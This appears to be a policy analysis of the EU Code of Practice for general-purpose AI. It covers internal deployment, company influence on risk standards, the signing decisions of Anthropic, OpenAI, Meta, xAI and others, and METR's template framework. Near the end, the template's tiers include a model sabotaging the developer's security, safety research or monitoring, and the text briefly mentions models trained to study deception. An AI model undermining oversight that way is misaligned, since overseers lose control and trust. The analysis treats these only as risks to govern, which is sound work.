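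### Models used only inside the company

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Whether the Code covers this use depends on what the company intends to do with the model.

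The Code clearly applies to models awaiting release. Signatories may proceed with the "development" or "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. The European Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. But the first full assessment and the Model Report aren't due until market release, and before then the Code requires only lighter tests at points the developer chooses. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without the AI Office seeing a report on it.

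The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market, even if the company never sells it, when the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An in-house model that screens job applicants in Paris would be an example. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

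*Models used only for AI research* are the hardest case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties also do not apply to a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model used only to help its researchers fits both descriptions.

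Pistillo considers the question open but sees a good argument for coverage. To get useful research out of a model, a company usually has to build it into a system with tools and access to its code. Under another passage of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider puts such a system into service, which can include the provider's own use in the EU. The Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research, but he reads this narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates laboratory-scale research from research aimed at products. On his reading, the exemption would cover a small model trained to show how deception arises but not one that helps build the company's next commercial model.

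His argument is strongest on the law's purpose, because a rule that left out the most capable models would be odd in a law about systemic risk. It is weaker on the wording, because Recital 97 also specifically excludes internal processes, and a court might prefer that exclusion to the general rule about systems. The better argument may be that a model which does much of the work on the next product is "essential" to providing it. Both arguments could still fail if an American company used the system only in its American offices. The Act covers some AI systems abroad when people use their output in the EU, but that provision does not mention models.

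Apollo Research, in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), contrasts this uncertainty with California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The Code gives the AI Office only indirect information about models that never reach the market. A signatory's report on a released model must describe how the signatory uses that model to develop, oversee or test others, and whether it plans to use other AI models to improve the released one. Its Framework must also forecast when it will have a model in a higher risk tier, whether or not it plans to sell that model. The AI Office could use these answers to ask about an internal model, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting on one.

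## Did industry practice set the bar? The text and the dispute over it

The claim that the Code copied the companies can mean that its drafters adopted the form of company frameworks, that they adopted the content, or that they let the companies decide how strict the standard would be. Supporters and critics have both pointed to the overlap. Hours before the Code came out, Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, argued against delay partly because the rules "reflect what many companies already do". A month later the Dutch organisation ALLAI, whose president had taken part in the drafting, criticised the same overlap. It wrote in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that the Framework and Model Reports "effectively formalise existing industry practices", and named the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

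### The form of the company frameworks

ALLAI is largely right about the Code's form, and few people dispute this. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, wrote that the required Framework mirrors the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic but is more specific. She works for the AI Office but was writing for the think tank Interface. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that rates company frameworks, made the same comparison in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He also likened the Model Report to the model cards developers already publish.

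Prović attributed the resemblance to a wider consensus. The G7 process, British and US guidance and the Seoul commitments all call for risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny, and she thought the Code mainly gave these norms legal weight. Her account is fair, but it doesn't rule out company influence, since the Seoul commitments resemble frameworks that companies had already published.

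A shared structure is weak evidence of equal strictness. A regulator could keep the tiers but write in its own limits, and a company could use the same tiers with every limit set too high for its models ever to reach.

### The content of the company frameworks

Whether the Code copied the content depends on which company one compares it with. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, went through the commitments one by one in a talk in August 2025. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, described companies as "cherry picking" practices, with none ahead of the others on every point. His examples, together with Anthropic's earlier security standard, show how scattered the precedents were:

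| Duty in the safety chapter | Nearest company practice by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Written risk scenarios (2.2) | Meta described some in public |
| Statement of how the model should behave (7.1) | OpenAI published one |
| Executives who own the risks (8.1) | xAI's policy contained the idea |
| A body that oversees risk (8.1) | OpenAI's safety advisory group |
| Security against insiders (6.1) | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, until May 2025 |
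| Estimates of probability and severity (3.4) | None in public, though some companies probably made them internally |

Most of these duties had a precedent somewhere, but every company would have to do something new. Papadatos similarly noted that no company framework thoroughly covered all four specified risks, and that Meta's left out loss of control. He also listed risk modelling, risk estimates, outside evaluation and incident reporting as advances on current practice.

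According to Caroli and Uuk, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade body, acknowledged at the Paris summit that the Code largely corresponds to industry best practice. They paraphrase the Forum and don't quote it. The summit took place in February 2025, so the Forum can only have meant a draft, most likely the December one. That draft still had numerical targets, which the chairs later dropped, but it did not yet make outside testing the default. The remark is compatible with Papadatos's list, because a duty can match the best practice in an industry and still exceed what each company does. It is also compatible with the companies' complaint that the Code exceeded the AI Act, because a developer may do something by choice and still object when a regulator expects it.

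Some duties that look copied from company policies go beyond what companies actually did. Campos pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI its deep research tool, well before publishing their system cards, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests came before the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on protecting model weights.

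The frameworks were also a weak model, and copying them unchanged would have given the Code a low starting point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives them low scores and notes that legislators use them as a source and point of reference.

The final text moved back towards existing practice on whistleblowers. Campos recalled that the first three versions included protection for them but the fourth and last did not. He suspected pressure from the companies but was not sure. The final text keeps only a reference to an existing EU directive and a few examples of good internal conduct. Prović thought the directive would probably not protect staff in the United States. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs conceded that current legal protections were limited and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel for AI whistleblowers.

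### "Best practice", "state of the art" and "appropriate"

The claim that the companies set the strictness of the standard rests partly on the glossary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, define three terms there:

- *Best practice* means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time.
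- *State of the art* means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice.
- *Appropriate* means suitable and necessary for assessing or limiting systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced.

The definition of best practice looks like a gift to the companies, because they alone decide what counts. But outside the glossary the term occurs only once, in a rule on record-keeping (Measure 10.1). The duties themselves mostly use the other two terms, and the choice between them follows a pattern:

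| At least the state of the art | Appropriate |
|---|---|
| The Framework as a whole | Risk scenarios |
| Model evaluations | Risk tiers and other acceptance criteria |
| Risk modelling and risk estimates | The safety margin |
| Methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Safety mitigations |
| Methods for testing safeguards | Security mitigations |

The stricter term mostly governs how developers measure risk, while the looser one governs how much risk they accept and how they mitigate it. The AI Act probably explains part of this difference, since Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but has no such wording for mitigation.

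A recital narrows the gap: in it, Signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception is hard to meet, but a recital only guides interpretation, and "often" leaves room for dispute. The AI Office has a better argument based on the first row of the table. A Signatory's tiers are part of its Framework, which must be state of the art, so the Office could say that careless tiers make the whole document fall short.

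Suppose that eight developers all test for biological risk with written questions and accept this as the best method. A university then shows that supervised trials with human participants predict danger much better. The written questions are still best practice, but the trials are now the state of the art, so a developer that keeps using only the questions no longer meets Measure 3.2, even if all eight agree to keep using them.

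Now suppose the same eight agree that a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe is tolerable. University research could improve the estimate of that chance, but it could not prove them wrong about how much danger the public should bear. So even the strictest reading of "state of the art" does not settle the most important choice, which is how much risk to accept.

Campos put great weight on the term "state of the art". He expected the AI Office to update its view of it from time to time, and thought that good research might become something the Office asks for within 8 to 12 months. Before the Code, he said, researchers could only try to persuade a company to adopt their method, which rarely worked if it cost anything. The chapter sets out no procedure for such updates, but signatories accept that they will interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, so his expectation has a basis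 in the text.

Companies can also influence what counts as "state of the art". Under another recital, a developer that achieves equal or better safety by a more efficient method has advanced the state of the art. This is reasonable, since more efficient methods are easier for others to adopt, but developers will have a strong incentive to argue that tests that use fewer resources are just as good.

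### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Developers write the first version of this standard by defining their own tiers and the criteria for accepting a risk. ALLAI called this unacceptable and made two arguments, one much stronger than the other.

ALLAI argued that every systemic risk is unacceptable, so the Code should not refer to acceptable ones. Taken literally, that would keep any model that helps chemists off the market, because it would also give some small help to poisoners. The AI Act instead requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it directs drafters to make the measures proportionate, which assumes that some risk remains. ALLAI also asked what reasons, other than commercial ones, could justify releasing a model that has been shown to make weapons development easier. One answer is that safeguards may remove most of that help while the same knowledge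 remains useful in medicine.

ALLAI's argument about who decides is much better. It held that governments and courts should judge these risks, which fall on people who have no say in the company and no share of its profits. It proposed that developers at least show what public benefit justifies the risk. The report described in the first draft included any cost-benefit analysis behind a release, and the final text has nothing similar. But ALLAI's proposal could backfire, because companies find it easy to describe large benefits, and a developer that may weigh benefits against risks could justify more danger than a fixed limit would allow.

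ALLAI also welcomed the removal of the tier at which a risk became unacceptable, though the change looks like a loosening. It feared that under the earlier drafts developers would step in only when a model was heading for that tier and no safeguard worked. Under the final text they must act whenever a risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be. But without that tier, outsiders have no stated stopping point against which to check developers.

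Papadatos accepted company discretion for the time being because he thought regulators could not yet set sound thresholds for every risk. He wanted later rules to set those thresholds, and pointed to aviation, where aircraft makers must meet a limit they do not choose themselves, of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He converted this to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

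Campos gave an example to illustrate the format of an AI risk estimate, not to forecast the risk. A developer might say that, with certain safeguards, a model at the ASL-3 level of ability has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being misused to kill more than a thousand people. A signatory could write that range in its Model Report and argue that it is acceptable. Another could set its limit at 0.01 per cent, at least a hundred times lower. Neither the Code nor the Act sets a number that would put either signatory in breach.

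The AI Office does not have to accept either answer. Each signatory must justify how its tiers ensure that risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and keep records of its key decisions and choice of methods, which the Office can inspect. Because the Office receives every Framework unredacted, it can compare the two companies and ask the laxer one to explain its choice. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company's own tier cannot override its legal duty to mitigate the risk.

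That does limit their discretion, but the limit will be hard to enforce. The Office would have to argue that a tier is not "appropriate" without a number to cite, against a company that knows the model far better. The chairs clearly saw this problem. They asked the Commission to expand the unit responsible for AI safety to 100 staff, and warned that constant urgent deadlines meant nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development.

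### Standards that depend on models already released

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is one of two that tie the standard to what companies have already done. Because models released before the Code can serve as references, the level of risk that companies had accepted by July 2025 became a baseline for later models of similar ability. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time.

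Campos defended the exemption as a way to concentrate effort on the frontier. If Anthropic trains large, medium and small Claude models together and shows that the large one is safe, it needs to do little extra for the others, as long as they have similar safeguards. ALLAI replied that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how. The exemption's conditions on new harm scenarios and known differences partly address this objection. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full process.

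But benchmark scores do not measure how many people use a model. A small, cheap model that scores no higher than its reference model may reach far more users, and the AI Act lists reach among the factors that make a risk systemic. The exemption matters less at the frontier, since a clearly more capable model does not qualify for it.

The other exemption lifts the security duty from any model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year, the Code will stop requiring a developer to secure a closed model about a year after release. The developer's other duties, including those on safety mitigations, continue. The reasoning is sound when the open model is better at everything. The chairs do not say what happens if it is better at most things but worse at biology, where theft of the closed model would still matter. The company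 that publishes the stronger weights might not have signed the Code.

### The argument that the Code asks too much

Much of the public criticism was instead that the EU was regulating too much. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan of Meta, who said that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. US Vice President JD Vance had called in Paris for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", and the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called an attack on American technology companies. The two officials were objecting to European regulation in general, so their remarks are not evidence of how strict the safety chapter is.

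Google raised more specific objections in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, which conceded that the final version was better than the early ones but warned of departures from copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright objection concerns a different chapter from the one on safety. The text gives some support to the worry about delay. The safety chapter creates no approval step, but finding outside evaluators and giving them 20 business days could delay a release. The text gives little support to the worry about trade secrets. The AI Office sees almost everything, but EU law obliges it to keep the information confidential, and companies may remove commercial secrets from what they publish.

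*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* makes the most detailed case. It is an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, apparently from industry. The table compares the paper's main objections to the March draft of the safety rules with the text the chairs finally published.

| Objection to the March draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation should be optional | Still the default, with two exceptions |
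| Required qualifications for test teams, such as a PhD, are too rigid | Indicative only, and three years' relevant work can be enough |
| An early assessment of each model, soon after notification, is premature | Removed |
| Harmful manipulation should not be on the compulsory list | Still on it |
| Tests should cover only the languages a developer supports | No rule on languages |
| Developers should not have to report near misses | Needed only where a pattern seems connected to a serious incident |

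The changes may have had other causes, and the Code did not follow the paper on the two points that matter most. On outside evaluation, the paper had a good legal argument. Recital 114 of the AI Act allows internal or external testing as appropriate, so a code that makes outside testing the default goes beyond the legal minimum. The paper also argued that nobody had yet established how to judge outside assessors. Papadatos supported the rule because companies should not grade their own work, which is a good reason to want it but does not answer the legal point. A better answer is that the Code is voluntary and developers may show compliance in other ways.

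The objection to the manipulation risk was that persuasion depends on the product built around a model, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative systems. An earlier analogy from Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, helps to answer it. She said that regulators set safety standards for car engines instead of separately certifying each vehicle that uses one. The ban also does little to stop someone abroad from using a capable model to mislead European voters. Still, the paper was right that this risk is hard to measure by testing a model alone.

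In April, an article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, argued that the draft introduced new requirements when it was supposed to clarify existing ones, a complaint Meta and Google had also made during the drafting. The article also objected that the drafting had no legal rules of procedure or oversight by the member states, and that it went ahead when formal standards bodies had barely begun their work. The final text further supports the first complaint because it includes random samples of test outputs, separate risk and audit functions, and free access for outside evaluators after release, none of which Article 55 mentions.

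Smaller developers had different concerns. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) praised parts of the third draft but said that its choice of systemic risks, combined with weaker transparency rules, was concerning for smaller actors. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models, and many of its users lack the staff of a large laboratory. The narrow scope that the chairs expected would partly address this concern if the Commission keeps to it. Prović estimated that about 33 models were already above the computing threshold.

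Both camps can be right about the text because they are talking about different parts of it. The Code has demanding rules on what developers test, who checks the results, what developers write down and when the regulator receives it, but it demands little about outcomes, since no limit on risk applies to every company. Kaplan and the industry paper objected to the procedural rules, while ALLAI objected mainly to the freedom over outcomes.

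Brando Benifei, who had led negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, said in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati had objected to the private access behind such concessions, but the concessions also weakened the companies' argument that the final text was unworkable.

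### A global standard, and for whom

The chairs, who wrote the chapter, called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. Their praise for their own work counts for little, but Campos and Papadatos reached similar conclusions. Papadatos expected that companies might find one set of procedures easier to run than several, and that lawmakers elsewhere would borrow from the Code. Campos said the company representatives he had spoken with gave the Code far higher priority than voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments. This is anecdotal but unsurprising, since the Code is tied to a law with fines. SaferAI also has an interest in the subject, having co-written a framework for the developer G42 and advised on others.

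Campos was much less enthusiastic about the commitment that decides whether a model is safe enough. He said it generalized "something pretty close" to what companies were already doing, and he thought the main gain was the requirement that tiers be measurable. Few companies had said in advance which test score would make them stop. He also believed the Code would rule out the interim safeguards in Anthropic's RSP, but the text does not clearly support him. Under Measure 4.2, the decision depends only on whether the risks are acceptable, so interim safeguards would pass if they gave the same assurance as the full ones, which Anthropic had promised they would.

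Campos expected the Code to do more for the best companies than for the worst. Careful developers would find better ways to estimate risk, which others could then adopt. The least careful would do as little as they could get away with, and he doubted that the EU could stop them on its own. Papadatos had a similar doubt about the fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He thought a fine of that size might be just another cost for a company that already spends far more than it earns.

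## Anthropic signs, and the other developers choose (July and August 2025)

Developers had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the Code, between its publication on 10 July 2025 and 2 August, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission asked each company to have someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, sign a form and email it in. Signing signals that the company intends to adhere to the Code, and the company can withdraw its signature at any time.

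| Developer | Announcement (2025) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | By 11 July | Sign |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Sign, if the AI Board approved the text |
| Microsoft | 18 July | "Likely" to sign |
| Meta | 18 July | Refuse |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Sign |
| Google | 30 July | Sign, with reservations |
| xAI | 31 July | Sign the safety chapter only |

### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign the Code. It argued that the industry needs transparency rules that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and mitigate risks. It said the Code provides a baseline for this by making safety frameworks mandatory, and that these frameworks "build upon" the RSP. Because the Code is voluntary, the frameworks are mandatory only for companies that sign. The only risks Anthropic named were catastrophic ones, particularly those from CBRN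 weapons. CBRN weapons were the main concern of the RSP but are one of four specified risks in the Code.

Anthropic also gave economic reasons, citing an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s and pointing to early uses at the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the European Parliament. It wanted Europe to combine "public visibility" into safety practices with flexibility for companies. The Code requires less visibility than Anthropic was already providing, because the public may get only summaries.

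Anthropic signed the code soon after its announcement. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed it among the developers that had signed by 1 August, and it is on the Commission's list.

### Whether the Code builds on Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's claim to "build upon" the RSP is almost a truism if it meant the Framework it would write for itself, since a company with a two-year-old policy would be unlikely to start over. If it meant the Code's origins, the claim is partly right. The Code, like the RSP, pairs capability levels with safeguards, and the RSP probably also reached the drafters indirectly, through the Seoul commitments.

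But the chairs never named Anthropic as a source, and several of the Code's duties, such as estimating the probability of harm, had no counterpart in the RSP. The phrase "build upon" is fair if it means the Code keeps the RSP's basic form and adds to it.

OpenAI had made a similar claim for itself ten days earlier. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it listed its Preparedness Framework, system cards, network of outside testers and Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and wrote that this work had been "instrumental" in setting industry standards and informing the Code. OpenAI has the better claim to some parts of the Model Report, since Campos had named its published statement of model behaviour as the nearest precedent for one of them.

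Neither company tied its claim to a particular clause. Both had a reason to present the Code as an extension of their own work, since this made them look responsible and supported the argument that their existing practices should count as compliance. The evidence best fits the view that the RSP was the first of several company policies whose common form the drafters adopted.

### Flexibility, and who fills in the details

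Anthropic also argued that good rules change with the technology. As an example, it cited its latest revision of the RSP, which "clarified which actors are in-scope" for the ASL-3 security standard. This May 2025 change dropped protection against sophisticated insiders, which made it an awkward example, because the Code's Security Goal covers insiders. Anthropic said that it had based the change on a better understanding of the threats, and a fixed rule can make a company spend money on the wrong threats. But Anthropic had used its flexibility to narrow a promise, and under the Code it would have to explain such a change to the AI Office.

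Anthropic also wrote that the industry was still developing best practices for the risks the Code covers, and that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum" play a critical role in setting common standards. The Forum is the developers' trade body, so it is not independent of the industry, though it is independent of any one company.

The Code leaves much of the detail for such groups to write. The law firm Paul Weiss observed that the drafters had cut back the detail on what frameworks should contain, and suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a "market-led consensus". If the Forum supplies that consensus, the companies will have provided much of the frameworks' detail as well as their form. The AI Office could still reject the consensus, because the Code's "state of the art" can go beyond what providers have agreed among themselves.

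### Anthropic's interest in the Code

A company benefits when a rule resembles its own policy. Anthropic already had the staff, the tests and a written framework, while a competitor without them would have to build them or defend an alternative. A rule that covers competitors also makes it less likely that a rival will go ahead without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, a situation in which the RSP let Anthropic consider lowering its own. The public shares this second benefit if fewer companies are tempted to weaken their safeguards.

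Signing offered any developer legal advantages. According to the law firm Bristows, the Commission may treat a company's signature as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

However, Anthropic also accepted duties that its own policy lacked. It now had to set measurable tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, use outside evaluators by default, arrange internal audits and report serious incidents within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, argued in *The Week in AI Governance* that signing considerably strengthened the companies' commitments and added a way to enforce them. "Even Anthropic will be forced to step up parts of their game," he wrote. Mowshowitz often criticises AI companies for doing too little about the danger of human extinction, so his approval is harder to dismiss than praise from within the industry.

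Anthropic could have refused to sign, as Meta did, and offered the RSP as its own way of complying. Its decision to sign suggests that it did not consider the extra duties too burdensome. Its motive cannot be inferred from that decision, because a company would have signed whether it wanted stronger rules or an easier relationship with the regulator.

### The other companies that signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code, as MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* names Mistral among the European companies that had recently asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Signing was consistent with that request, because once the Commission had refused to postpone the duties, the Code was the clearest available guide to meeting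 them. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, so the Code could require much more new work from it than from Anthropic.

OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving "the current version" of the text, which gave the member states a reason not to reopen it. OpenAI called for simple compliance for start-ups and announced plans for data centres, schools and government partnerships in Europe on the same day. It described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers and business customers, which is probably reason enough to want good relations with the regulator.

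Microsoft signed the code after its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it was "likely we will sign" but that the company still had to read the documents. In the interview, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also said that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

Google signed the Code without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). In February, a Google executive had complained that the draft's provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far, the Deccan Herald reported. The final text kept outside testing as the default, so Google accepted a rule it had opposed. It promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate", which suggests that it expected to continue arguing about how the office applied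 the rules.

### xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that the other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an over-reach, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. For a developer with its own framework, then, the chapter closest to company practice was the easiest to accept. Mowshowitz thought the safety chapter by far the most important, and was content as long as xAI took it seriously.

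Meta did not sign any part of the Code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Joel Kaplan wrote that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He did not identify any of those measures. When he first rejected the Code in February, he said that Meta would not sign it in its present form. That left room for the company to change its mind, but it still refused after two later versions.

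Meta had joined the Seoul commitments and published its own framework, so it did not object to the basic form. But under the Code, a regulator would receive that framework and could hold the company to it. The European Commission denies that the Code adds to the Act, since the Code is voluntary guidance and creates no obligations. This is legally correct, but in practice the Commission also uses the Code as a reference point for companies that refuse to sign it.

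### What a company must do if it does not sign

A developer that stays out of the Code still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission expects it to:

- show by other adequate means that it meets its duties;
- report to the AI Office the measures it has taken;
- explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code;
- be ready for more requests for information, and for access to test its models, over their whole life.

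The Commission would make the extra requests because it will know less about how such a company complies. It also expects to need more detail about later changes to the company's models.

A developer that has not signed might do all its pre-release testing itself. In a gap analysis, it would note that the Code makes outside evaluators the default and argue that its own tests still meet Article 55. It could cite Recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal testing. The AI Office might accept this, or might ask for access and test the model itself. The drafters' choices therefore also affect Meta, which has not signed: it may depart from the Code, but it should expect to justify each significant difference.

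A company that signs part of the Code gets the benefits only for that part. xAI therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately.

The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. The Commission could not fine any developer until 2 August 2026 anyway, so the promise mainly let developers sign before they were fully ready, which made a quick decision in July less risky.

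### The adequacy finding

On 1 August, one day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. The Commission found that it "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The confirmation met OpenAI's condition and allowed signatories to rely on the Code to show compliance.

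The finding concerned whether the Code covers each legal duty. For example, the Commission matched the rules on incident reporting and cybersecurity to the corresponding points of Article 55 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). The Commission did not assess any company's Framework and could not have judged the strictness of risk tiers that companies had not yet submitted.

The Commission acknowledged that the Code had no formal key performance indicators, which the chairs had removed in March, but considered the Code's reporting commitments adequate for the time being. Article 56 of the AI Act calls for such indicators only "as appropriate", so the Commission's position was defensible. But without indicators, the Commission has to judge the companies' performance from documents the companies write themselves.

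Three weeks was a short time for the assessment. The Commission had little practical choice but to approve the Code, because a negative finding would have left developers with new legal duties and no approved way of meeting them. The Commission can reassess the Code later, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. If the text changes, signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new version.

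### The complaint from Washington

In the spring of 2025, before the Code was final, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing adoption of the draft as it stood, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

On 30 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, criticised the signing in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Asked about American companies that had agreed to follow the Code, he said the Europeans had them "over the barrel of a gun" (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He thought the companies had to sign or face a much more stringent law that the EU had not really defined, and that they gave in because they wanted access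 to a large market.

Kratsios had a point that companies were under pressure to sign. Article 55 is short and general, and a company that interprets it alone takes a greater legal risk than one that follows an approved text. But signing does not exempt a company from the Act. Companies did have a choice, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter, although either decision meant more work and more scrutiny. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a former EU policymaker strongly rebutted Kratsios's view that the Code was a last-minute tactic to rescue an inadequate law.

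Nemitz and Oueslati had described the opposite pressure a month earlier, with companies weakening the text by threatening not to sign. Both accounts can be true, because the Commission wanted well-known signatories and the companies wanted legal certainty.

Kratsios preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnostics. That works for products with a clear use, but it is less obvious which regulator would deal with a general-purpose model that helps someone make a weapon. He did say that the federal government had a responsibility to evaluate CBRN risks, using experts from places such as its national laboratories. He therefore agreed that the danger Anthropic had emphasised should be studied, but not that it should be the main driver of AI policy.

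### Who is on the list

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI had still signed only the safety chapter. Meta and all Chinese developers were still absent, including Zhipu.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments. The list had 28 names in April 2026, and the companies that have since dropped off it were small.

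Most of the safety chapter's duties matter to only a few of these companies, because many are small or specialist firms without models that carry systemic risk. A company without such a model may still sign the chapter, but the Commission then expects it to say which of its models the chapter will cover.

The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the Code consistently. They can regularly discuss questions the text leaves open there, such as what makes a risk tier "appropriate".

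## Company frameworks after the Code (August 2025 to July 2026)

Company frameworks helped shape the Code, which could in turn influence the frameworks of the developers that signed it. Outsiders can only partly judge whether it did. Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, so the public evidence is mostly the policies that companies choose to publish. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, so a company that revised its policy in late 2025 may have been responding to either the Code or SB 53.

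### METR's template

METR, which had worked on the idea behind the RSP, turned the Code into a template policy for developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes the commitments of an imaginary developer and draws on the Code's safety chapter and METR's own survey of company frameworks. METR released it into the public domain so that real developers could copy it.

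The Code tells signatories to define risk tiers but gives no examples. In the August 2025 version, METR supplied some:

- *Cyber offence*: the model can carry out damaging attacks for no more than human experts would cost. The test is a 50 per cent success rate on hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours.
- *Chemical and biological weapons*: the model's guidance significantly raises the chance that a non-expert succeeds with a weapon able to kill more than 100 people.
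- *AI research*: the model completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it makes researchers more than twice as fast.
- *Sabotage*: the model could undermine the developer's own security, safety research or monitoring.

METR reminded developers that they should define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation. It also warned that the Code prescribes none of these tiers and that the safeguards METR had matched to them might not be enough.

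The cyber tier closely resembles an example that the chairs gave in their March draft and then removed. The measure for biological weapons came from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all taken extra precautions with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the models might have reached a similar threshold. METR presumed that any model with similar test scores had reached it too, unless better evidence showed otherwise. This is stricter than waiting for proof, and it turns three voluntary precautions into a general rule. The framework, though written to fit the Code, therefore took its most important measurement from industry practice.

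The Code requires at least one tier that a developer's models have not reached, so these three companies would need to add a higher one. METR suggested a tier for models that bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme, but left the drafting to the companies.

METR's safeguards include two steps that the Code does not require. Before using a model in the AI research tier internally, a developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off a dangerous acceleration in AI. A governance board and an outside organisation would both have to approve the safety case.

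METR revised the template on 18 November 2025. The new version:

- adds SB 53 as a source, with a key that separates passages derived from the Code or the AI Act, passages derived from SB 53, and passages derived from neither;
- adds a section on reporting risks from internal use, a subject on which SB 53 is clearer than the Code;
- sets out when to run lighter tests, for example at every doubling of effective compute and before the company gives new teams access to the model;
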